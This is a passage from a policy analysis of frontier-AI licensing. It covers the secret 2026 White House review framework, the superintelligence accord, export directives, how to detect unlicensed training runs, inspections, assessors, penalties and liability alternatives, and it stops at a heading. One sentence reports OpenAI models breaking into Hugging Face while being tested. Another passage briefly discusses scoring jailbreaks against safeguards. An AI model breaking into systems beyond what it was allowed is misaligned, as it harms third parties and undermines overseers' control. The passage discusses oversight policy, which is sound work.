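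The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the text. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials showed the final version to invited companies on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it.

People briefed on the document described parts of it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes secure storage for models under review, limits on which employees could use them, and detailed access logs. Various officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the review. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release.

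Excluding open models from the framework is hard to defend on safety grounds, since nobody can recall published weights. It also leaves out the best Chinese models. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called the framework the wrong tool for those models because it depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

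More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else working without knowing what the framework contains. Some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, according to Forlini, but a newcomer that was not there would not know how to prepare for a review. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

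### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of its board.

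The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and applies from training onwards. But it does not give the government the power to grant or refuse approval. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

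Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date. These standards are internal, so an auditor could confirm that a company had met them all even if they were weak.

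### What a statutory licence would add

The order and the June directive each contain some parts of a licensing system:

| Part of a licence | Executive Order 14409 | June export directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Nobody; developers may ask for a review | Anthropic, to give foreign nationals access to two models |
| Criteria | A classified threshold for coverage; no pass mark for release | None published |
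| Deadline for a decision | None, though government access lasts up to 30 days | None published |
| Reasons | None required | The letter gave no details |
| Appeal | None; section 5(c) creates no enforceable rights | Little access to the courts |
| Penalty for going ahead | None | Up to 20 years in prison for a wilful breach |

The order defines a process but has no legal force, so a developer could follow every step and still receive an export directive three days after release. Something close to this happened to Fable under the directive, which had legal force but almost no visible process. Anthropic had worked with the US government and other testers on the model's safeguards for weeks before the launch, but that work did not produce a decision it could rely on afterwards.

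A statute might not supply everything in the first column. New York's A3356, for example, sets no deadline for a first licence and does not require reasons for refusing one. But legislators can see and fix such gaps in a bill, which the public could not do with the August framework.

### Whether this is licensing in all but name

Critics on the left and right think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to one, though no single step does. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Reddy explains that a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice because the benchmark is secret, so a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model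 is covered, and because the choice of early partners makes participation commercially valuable.

The critics who describe de facto licensing are right in Anthropic's case, and "de facto" understates it, because from 12 to 30 June the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable or Mythos. The Center for American Progress goes too far only in calling the directive a stark contradiction of the June order, because the order's text did not change export powers.

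OpenAI's case is less clear. The company could lawfully have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market. Google's case is weaker still, because giving officials early access does not show that the company waited for their permission. Only a developer's refusal of a request would show how voluntary the system is, and a company with a major launch at stake has little reason to refuse.

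The critics also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company while its competitor goes ahead. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made people suspect that the June directive was a punishment. Some evidence suggests it wasn't, since the complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back too. But outsiders can't tell whether it was a punishment without published reasons.

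Officials can have a conflict of interest even when they hold no grudge. In April, the White House was reportedly worried about its own supply of Mythos while deciding who else should have the model. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### The case for flexible powers

The administration argues that AI is developing too fast for a permanent licensing system, and that such a system would burden American companies and help China. Agencies already have powers they can use in an emergency, and officials can revise a private framework as models change. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a longer federal tradition of relying on voluntary testing and existing authority.

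Speed is the strongest argument for approval without a licensing statute. The Commerce Department stopped Fable three days after its release, whereas the FRONTIER Act would normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The agencies had 60 days to develop the hacking benchmark. If METR's trend holds, models' time horizons grow by a factor of only about 1.5 in that time, far less than during an ordinary rulemaking.

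The government's speed was less useful if, as Anthropic's evidence indicates, officials withdrew a model over abilities that its weaker competitors shared. Cyber defenders lost access along with everyone else. An ordinary hearing before the suspension would have taken too long if the danger had been real. But requiring officials to give Anthropic their evidence in writing within a day or two would hardly have slowed them down, and might have shortened the shutdown.

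Existing powers also did not address accidents during testing, which are a more serious problem. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while being tested. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, after much of the internal testing, so the review does little about such accidents. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

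Keeping the test itself secret is defensible. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, developers could train models to do badly on them, and criminals would learn which weaknesses worried the government most. These risks do not justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a critic of heavy regulation, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

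### A quick test for one kind of danger

The order shows that legislators can act before a test is finished by giving an agency a short deadline to build one. But hacking is one of the easier abilities to test, and the NSA already employs people who know how to attack computers. The laboratory trial of beginners growing viruses lasted 56 days, so an agency with the same 60-day deadline would have had only four days left to design such a trial, recruit the beginners and interpret the results.

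Even for hacking, the benchmark addresses only part of the decision. It measures what a model can do, while the dispute over Fable was about whether its safeguards would stop people from using those abilities. Anthropic admits that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and it is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

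Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could find the same flaws. It might score high on the last, because asking a model to fix some code is not an obscure trick. Whether Fable should have stayed online would then depend on how the regulator combined the scores. It might ignore the jailbreak if it multiplied them but act on it if it added them. Legislators could let the regulator choose the formula, but they would still have to decide whether developers may see it.

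A licensing statute could keep the hacking tasks classified but make public which abilities the test covers, how long officials have to decide, what follows from a high score and who hears an appeal. A judge with a security clearance could examine the secret evidence. The developer still could not look up the pass mark, so the statute should at least entitle it to a binding answer before it releases the model.

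## Detecting and punishing unlicensed work

A developer has little reason to apply for a licence if it can train without one undetected. To enforce a licensing law, a regulator has to learn that a training run exists, establish what the developer trained, prove that the training broke the law and impose a penalty bigger than the developer's gain. The early steps are hard because software leaves few traces outside the computers that hold it.

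### Finding a training run

The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Performing 10^26 operations in about 94 days would take 25,000 H100 chips, which would draw around 35 megawatts with their servers and cooling, about as much as 110,000 British homes. The grid company and the building's owner would know about a site that size. A run of 10^25 operations over the same period needs only 2,500 chips and 3.5 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre.

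Outsiders can see only part of the world's computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, searched public sources and found about 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimated to hold 10 to 20% of the global total. Finding a computer also doesn't reveal how it is being used, since running a model for customers can keep chips as busy as training one. Governments lose track even of chips whose export they control. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024.

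A regulator can learn much more by requiring chip owners to report their clusters. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement and relies on developers to come forward.

Section 12 of ControlAI's May draft of the British superintelligence bill would require designated suppliers to send the Home Secretary regular returns, as well as keep records on their customers. Each return would give the supplier's total capacity and the share used by each customer whose use exceeds a set proportion of that total.

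A fixed number of chips would be a better threshold for naming customers than a proportion of the supplier's chips. If ministers set the proportion at 5%, a supplier with 200,000 H100s would not have to name a customer using 9,000 of them, even though those chips could perform 10^25 operations in 26 days at half their peak speed. A supplier with 1,000 chips, however, would have to name a customer using 60.

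The section is also poorly suited to developers that own their data centres. It covers anyone who "controls" computing power, but the customer records list the people the supplier makes it available to. A company that trains only its own models could report its total capacity and truthfully list no customers.

Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its chips to commit an offence. British banks and other firms already do this for money laundering and file more than 800,000 reports a year, far more than the police can investigate. AI suppliers have fewer large customers, so their reports might be easier to handle. But a cloud company usually can't see what a customer is training, and the draft requires it to record the customer's purpose only "so far as is known".

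Splitting a training run across suppliers makes detection less reliable. If a developer rents 2,500 chips from each of ten suppliers in different countries, each supplier sees an ordinary customer. The sites have to keep exchanging updates to the model, which slows training, but engineers are getting better at training this way. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold, so it is weak evidence that anyone could train a frontier model this way. A developer could also keep each run below the threshold and combine the results later.

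A regulator could add up each customer's use across suppliers if it knew which customers belonged to the same group. The British draft requires suppliers to record each customer's identity, but not who owns the customer. The regulator would also need foreign governments to share their figures.

### Inspecting systems and records

Once a regulator knows about a training run, it has to find out what the run produced. Under section 25 of the British draft, inspectors could enter business premises at a reasonable time without a warrant, copy records and make staff explain them. They could also operate and test any AI system, and bring in outside specialists.

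The inspector could order the company not to watch or record the tests, which would stop it from training its next model to pass them. This is a good idea but hard to enforce when the model runs on the company's own computers, which normally record every request.

The grounds for an inspection have gaps. The Home Secretary can send an inspector to a company without suspecting an offence if the company has reporting duties under section 12 or "monitoring obligations" under section 13. But section 13 creates no such obligations, so unless regulations add some, a developer that rents its chips could refuse a routine visit. Otherwise the Home Secretary needs reasonable grounds to suspect an offence of developing superintelligence or automating AI research. Ignoring the compulsory precautions is a separate offence, but suspicion of it is not a listed ground for inspection.

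Under section 517 of New York Assembly bill A3356, the secretary of state would regularly review each high-risk system's source code and "outcomes", taking into account its risk, its complexity and any earlier breaches. The code could show what the training software rewarded, but the outcomes would be better evidence of what the model learned.

After a review, the secretary could make binding recommendations, and the operator would have to produce a plan and timetable for carrying them out. If something unexpected happened, the operator could propose a new timetable, and the secretary would have 30 days to reject it.

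The bill would also require a licensed system to generate a log every time it operated, and the licensee would have to keep each log for ten years. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would accumulate 365 billion logs over that time. Inspectors could search the logs for signs of violations, but the logs would also contain an enormous amount of private information that someone could steal. The secretary could reduce that risk by limiting what the logs contain.

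Neither bill provides a way to check that a developer's training records are genuine. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes one. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a full record of each run. An inspector would pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints matched a declared run. The inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the training to confirm that the recorded data and code produced those weights.

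If a share f of the fingerprints came from an undeclared run, and the inspector checked n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one would be:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With 30 checks, an inspector would have a 96% chance of detecting a run that produced 10% of the fingerprints, but only a 26% chance if it produced 1%. Raising that 26% to 95% would take about 300 checks. The method also requires new software on the chips, and it can't detect anything on chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

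A breach is easier to prove under a licensing law than under the British ban. A prosecutor would have to show that a training run was above the threshold and that the developer had no licence, whereas the ban requires proof of intent or recklessness about a system that may not exist yet.

### Employees and self-reporting

Dozens of people usually work on a large training run, and any of them could report it. Under section 22 of the British draft, anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to a company's offence is also guilty of it, so these workers have good reason to worry about their own liability. To avoid liability, an employee must show that they did not intend to take part in anything illegal, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

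Section 24 would therefore need to protect employees who come forward. It requires the Home Secretary to set up anonymous channels within six months of royal assent, make retaliation a crime and grant immunity to people who report in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But the immunity covers prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4. Developing superintelligence is an offence under Part 2, and automating AI research is an offence under Part 3. On a literal reading, an engineer who reported an illegal run would be immune from prosecution for obstructing an inspector but could still face life in prison for having worked on the run. A court might read the words more generously, because Part 4 also contains the penalties for those offences, but a careful lawyer would still advise the engineer to wait for the regulations before reporting.

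Section 23 would create a similar scheme for people who report their own accidents, if they can show that they took prescribed precautions. It would also reduce the liability of anyone who gives useful information about somebody else's offence before coming under investigation. Competition authorities use the same method against cartels. In 2016 the truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel it belonged to. The method works well when several companies break the law together. For an illegal training run, the informant would more likely be an employee or a cloud supplier.

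In the United States, the June 2026 House draft would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal AI law. They would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). Double pay may still be small compensation for an engineer whose shares in the company are worth millions.

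The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety rules, contains no protection against retaliation. It would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but it would not require officials to review those reports, only the ones that developers send.

### Private assessors

Both U.S. House texts would rely on private experts for much of the checking. The June draft would have CAISI license "independent verification organisations" and require every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issue the licences, and only the very largest developers would need a licensed assessor as well as an ordinary auditor.

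A developer would have to show licensed assessors unredacted records, systems and anything else they reasonably needed, and let them question staff. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Assessors would have to describe any serious restriction in their reports. They would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer version first. The public would get a redacted copy.

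The developer would still choose and pay the assessor. An assessor would have perhaps five possible clients, so losing one would mean losing a fifth of its market. The FRONTIER Act bans paying an ordinary auditor according to the audit's result, but leaves the equivalent rules for licensed assessors to regulations. Applicants for an assessor license would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. The bill does not stop a developer from replacing a strict assessor with another licensed one.

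An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more truthfully when they are independent of the companies they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 factories that had to hire their own pollution auditors. For a random half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Bias is harder to catch in an assessment of an AI system, because it involves more judgement than a smoke reading.

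The FRONTIER Act contains part of this remedy. It would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check an earlier one. It would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. Congress could add the rest by collecting a fixed fee from each developer and assigning the assessors.

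Lawsuits would put little pressure on assessors. The bill makes them immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except claims for death or serious injury that the claimant can prove resulted from wilful misconduct. Without some immunity, few firms could insure themselves for this work. But the exception is so narrow that the threat of losing a licence would have to keep assessors careful.

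Private assessors would not be available quickly. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an assessor after the first suitable one got its licence.

### Penalties

The penalties range from a daily charge for missing paperwork to life in prison:

| Law or bill | Breach | Maximum for a company | Maximum for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
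| FRONTIER Act | Operating without registration | $10,000 a day | No prison |
| FRONTIER Act | Breaking reporting or assessment duties | $1 million a day | No prison |
| FRONTIER Act | Defying an emergency order | $10 million a day | 10 years, if wilful |
| EU AI Act | Breaking duties on general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | No prison |
| UK May draft | Developing superintelligence or automating AI research | 10% of turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater, plus daily fines | Life |
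| UK May draft | Hiding or falsifying required information | Unlimited fine | Two years |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Breaking the ban or the pause | Compulsory dissolution | 20 years |

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if:

chance of paying × size of fine > gain from breaking the law

Even a very large fine can fail to deter unlicensed work if detection is poor. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model 180 days early without permission. A fine of $1 million a day would total $180 million, so the developer would profit even if it were certain to pay. A fine of $10 million a day would total $1.8 billion, which would outweigh the expected gain if the chance of paying were above about 56%. For a fine of 10% of turnover, or $2 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%.

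The general civil penalty in New York's bill cannot exceed the developer's gain or the damage done, whichever is greater. If a breach does little damage, the penalty can take no more than the developer's profit from it, so the developer still gains on average if it has some chance of escaping the penalty. The bill's criminal penalties and the threat of losing a licence would have to deter such breaches.

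Fines set as a share of turnover scale with a company's size, but the British draft counts only the turnover of the "person" who committed the offence. A large company could train its models in a subsidiary with no sales. The subsidiary's maximum fine would then be £18 million, plus any daily fines, which also depend on turnover. Prosecutors could pursue the parent company, but they would have to prove that it directed the work. Counting the whole group's turnover would be simpler.

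Under the draft, a developer could also get life in prison for illegally building a superintelligent system, but only two years for destroying the required records to cover it up. Prosecutors could instead charge the developer with perverting the course of justice, which carries up to life in prison under English law, if they could show that it meant to obstruct a case.

After a conviction for developing superintelligence, the court would have to confiscate the weights, training data, research records and hardware involved, then destroy whatever was not needed as evidence. Destroying the weights makes sense because a fine would leave the dangerous model in existence, though the court could destroy only the copies it could reach. The hardware rule goes too far because it makes no exception for innocent owners. A cloud company might lose thousands of chips because of what a customer did with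 them.

A prison sentence is harder than a fine to treat as a business cost, because a company can't serve it for its executives. The American superintelligence bill would set a maximum sentence of 20 years, similar to the existing penalty for illegal work on nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. But long sentences make juries more reluctant to convict on disputed technical evidence.

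That bill would also allow a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as forcing a company to dissolve, give up its charter and stop doing business for good. The penalty would deter shareholders as well as managers, but a court could not undo a mistake. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after staff destroyed documents about Enron, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm, which had employed 85,000 people.

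### A wrong number in section 20

Section 13(9) of the British draft makes it an offence for a developer to ignore the compulsory precautions against dangerous skills. But section 20 sets the fine for "an offence under section 13(7)", which covers when the Home Secretary is to review the precautionary assessment and contains no offence. Read literally, the draft provides no penalty for ignoring the precautions.

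The most likely explanation is that the drafters added the two subsections on the precautionary assessment late, which moved the offence from (7) to (9), and forgot to update section 20. The draft has similar slips in sections 18 and 25, which refer to section 14(1) although section 14 has no subsections.

British courts can correct an obvious drafting mistake. In *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), the House of Lords held that judges can do this only if they are sure what the provision was for, that the drafter made a mistake, and what Parliament would have written instead. Section 13 creates only one offence, so the correction is easy to identify. But the Lords also warned that courts may have to read criminal laws more strictly, and a developer facing a fine based on its worldwide turnover could afford to argue the point for years.

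ControlAI had help from an experienced parliamentary lawyer, so any drafter could make this mistake. The FRONTIER Act has a similar fault. It refers to lettered subsections of its definitions section, but the paragraphs there are numbered. A developer needs one of these references to find out which compute threshold applies. The letters match the numbers in order, so a court would probably work out which paragraph was meant.

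The definition quoted by Pinsent Masons shows that the wording of the British bill changed slightly between May and September. It is unclear whether section 20 also changed. Anyone relying on the bill should check the reference in that section first, because it is easy to correct before the bill passes but may need another act afterwards.

### Developers and models abroad

The British offences apply only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. This could cover a company whose London staff plan and manage a training run in Texas. Courts could consider who approved the project, paid for it and allocated the chips. If the company moved those people to Texas, the offences would no longer apply.

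American law would formally reach further, because the FRONTIER Act covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company that offers its model to American customers. But officials would struggle to collect the fine if the company has no staff or property in the United States. They would have to put pressure on the American businesses that host, sell or pay for the model.

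In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download its models' weights from other websites and run them at home.

A licensing law could make it illegal to run such a model without a licence. That would deter a bank or a hospital but would do little to deter a criminal. New York's legislators seem to accept this. The findings in A3356 state that once dangerous code is accessible outside the country, no law or existing technology can adequately prevent its misuse. The findings use this to justify banning some systems before anyone builds them, but New York can't stop someone in another country from building one.

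Supporters of the superintelligence bans mostly agree that a ban in one country is not enough. Alex Sobel, who introduced the British bill, admitted in PoliticsHome that the bill alone might not deliver an international agreement. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues that a national ban needs international agreements alongside it, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). An agreement looked distant in September, when Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI".

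A government can switch off a model running on computers in its own territory, so Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* goes too far in arguing that even an emergency shutdown power can only work with international agreement. How much a country can achieve alone depends on its share of computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their sample and China 15%. An American licence could therefore cover most of the largest training runs without other countries' help, while a British one could not.

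### Staff and money

Existing AI testing bodies are small compared with older regulators. For 2024, Congress gave the American institute that became CAISI up to $10 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about $950 million that year and roughly 2,800 staff. Britain's AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff. The British institute has no power to inspect a company that refuses to cooperate.

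The June House draft would authorise ten times CAISI's 2024 funding and let it pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants. That funding would be about 3% of the $3.3 billion a year that a developer must spend on AI to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. The regulator can spend less than a developer because checking a training run costs much less than carrying it out, but it needs staff who can tell when a developer's records are wrong.

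The FRONTIER Act authorises no money. It would let the government charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The department would also have to license assessors, write several sets of rules within 180 days and review every incident report from developers. Congress would have to fund these duties separately.

New York's bill deals with the problem better. It would set licence fees high enough to cover the cost of running the system and make companies pay for their own inspections. Larger and riskier businesses would pay more. But the money would come from companies that apply for licences, while the hardest and most expensive work is finding those that don't.

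## Licensing compared with disclosure, audits and liability

A regulator without good tests will refuse some safe models, approve some dangerous ones and spend heavily on finding developers who never applied. A legislature could instead make developers publish what they know, have outsiders check their conduct, or let victims sue. Regulators need to know less in advance under these alternatives than under licensing, largely because the developer still decides whether to release a model.

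| Instrument | What legislators must settle first | When it takes effect | What it does about irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which developers to cover and what they must publish | At or before release | Gives warning but stops nothing |
| Compliance audit | Which promises the auditor checks | Usually once a year | May expose a broken promise in time |
| Liability | Who can sue, and for what | After an injury | Deters developers as far as they can pay |
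| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require | Before the activity starts | Adds money and perhaps an insurer's inspections |
| Licence | Who must apply, and who has to prove what | Before training or release | Prevents it if the regulator recognises the danger |

The lack of tests also weakens the alternatives to licensing. Guha and colleagues compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in 2023 and concluded that all four face similar technical and institutional problems. For example, a developer can't disclose an ability it has no way to measure. But a bad test does more damage under licensing, because it can keep a safe model off the market. Crash tests work because officials know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no settled set of uses to test.

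### Three state laws

California's disclosure law has applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's start in January 2027, though Illinois delays its main duties by a year. All three require a large developer, with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the rest:

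| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing required before development | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter than the final law. It required outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

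None of the three laws requires a safe result. The developer of Heron, a hypothetical model, could publish a plan that sets the danger level at taking control of 12 mock networks, report that Heron took control of ten, and release it the same day. The duty to follow the plan binds the company to some extent, but it also makes a strict plan riskier to publish than a vague one.

The reporting duties leave out much of what a future regulator would want to know. Under all three laws, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, or to harm on a catastrophic scale. If thieves copied Heron but had not yet hurt anyone, its developer would not normally have to report the theft.

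Two of Guha's co-authors have studied disclosure in other fields, with different results. Colleen Honigsberg found that hedge funds misreported their returns less after American regulation required them to disclose more. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined a well-known finding that hygiene grades in restaurant windows had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles by 20%. They found the same apparent fall in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Even if diners did respond to grades, the comparison would make AI disclosure look more effective than it is, because diners can avoid a dirty restaurant, while the victims of a pandemic that an AI model helped to cause may never have been customers of the company behind it.

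### A registration worded like a licence

From 1 January 2027, section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. As with registration under the FRONTIER Act, the statement covers little beyond names, offices, owners and contacts, and officials cannot refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The rule therefore does not work as a licence, though its wording resembles one. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same rule.

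A regulatory scheme's name is a poor guide to how it works. Guha and colleagues point out that American pesticide "registration" works as a licence, because officials weigh a product's costs and benefits before approving it.

Either state could move partway towards licensing without new legislation. Illinois officials decide the form of the statement, and New York officials can consider extra reporting duties, so both might try to demand test results. Neither could reject a filing on the grounds that the results were alarming. The filings would at least give a later licensing office a list of developers, contacts and a source of fees.

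### What a compliance audit can miss

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The auditor will judge whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to publish a plan, follow it and describe its risks honestly. This needs no agreed test of capability, so it is practical now. It also means that Heron's auditor would check whether the developer ran the network test promised in its plan, but not whether ten networks is too many.

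Such a check can fail badly, as it did with Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited the manufacturer's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It never examined the implants or the manufacturer's business records. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. The manufacturer then went bankrupt, and injured women sued TÜV Rheinland instead.

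An Illinois auditor can demand all the materials it reasonably needs, so it will see more than TÜV Rheinland did, but it cannot delay a release. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy, and by then the model may have been in use for months.

### Ball's case for learning first

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal law that mostly provides for studying AI before restricting it. Dean Ball is a former White House adviser who also co-wrote the case for regulating AI companies by their spending. He argues that the ordinary duty to take reasonable care suits a fast-changing technology better than licences or fixed rules do. A licensing law written in 2023 might well have missed small reasoning models such as o1-mini, which appeared a year later.

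The draft would require companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a safety framework stating which results would make them stop training or withhold a model. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce the requirement. Unlike the state laws, the draft does not expressly require a company to follow its framework, so if a company ignored its own stopping rule, the commission might have to argue that the company had deceived the public.

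Ball's definition of an incident is much better than the states'. It includes the theft of unreleased weights, even if nobody gets hurt, and the first time a model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds. Each company would have to commit to reporting incidents, but could set most of its own deadlines.

The draft would bar states for three years from placing new duties on AI development in four areas: pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. This "learning period" would probably override much of California's law. The list omits hacking, weapons and loss of control, so a state could apparently still require a licence for a model that posed those dangers, which is odd because the draft favours lawsuits over licensing.

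The draft's main weakness is that it does not require any agency to test models, collect results or report to Congress before the three years end. When the block on state laws then lapses, legislators might have learned little. Waiting makes sense when people can correct their mistakes, but it is harder to defend for published weights, because a harmful release can't be undone.

### Paying for harm afterwards

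The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in 1984. Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than officials do, and regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, which is one reason it is hard to settle whether liability or regulation suits it better.

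Suppose a safety measure costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. A company with assets of $20 billion can lose no more than that:

benefit to society = 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion

benefit to the company = 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million

The measure is worth far more to society than it costs, but a company that cares only about money won't pay for it. The threat of a lawsuit works far better when a model gives bad tax advice, because the developer can pay the full damages.

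Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available for compensation. American reactor owners must each buy $500 million of cover and contribute to a shared fund after a larger accident, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at roughly ten times that. Japanese law did not cap the plant owner's liability, but the company needed a government rescue.

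Insurers can also act as private inspectors. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and boilers exploded often enough for it to learn why. AI insurers have no such record of catastrophes to help them set premiums or distinguish careful developers from careless ones. They could require basic precautions, such as securing model weights, but to assess dangerous capabilities they would need the same tests that regulators lack.

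Under Ball's draft, courts would consider how a developer distributed its model and who had "material control" of it when the harm occurred. A developer has little control over other people's copies of an open-weight model, so the least reversible kind of release might lead to the least liability. But the draft creates no presumption either way, and a court could still find that publishing the weights was careless.

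Liability is still worth having alongside a licence, because it can cover small models, unforeseen uses and harms that the drafters of the rules did not list. But compensation cannot help people killed in a catastrophe, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody able to compensate the survivors.

### Licences that protect incumbents

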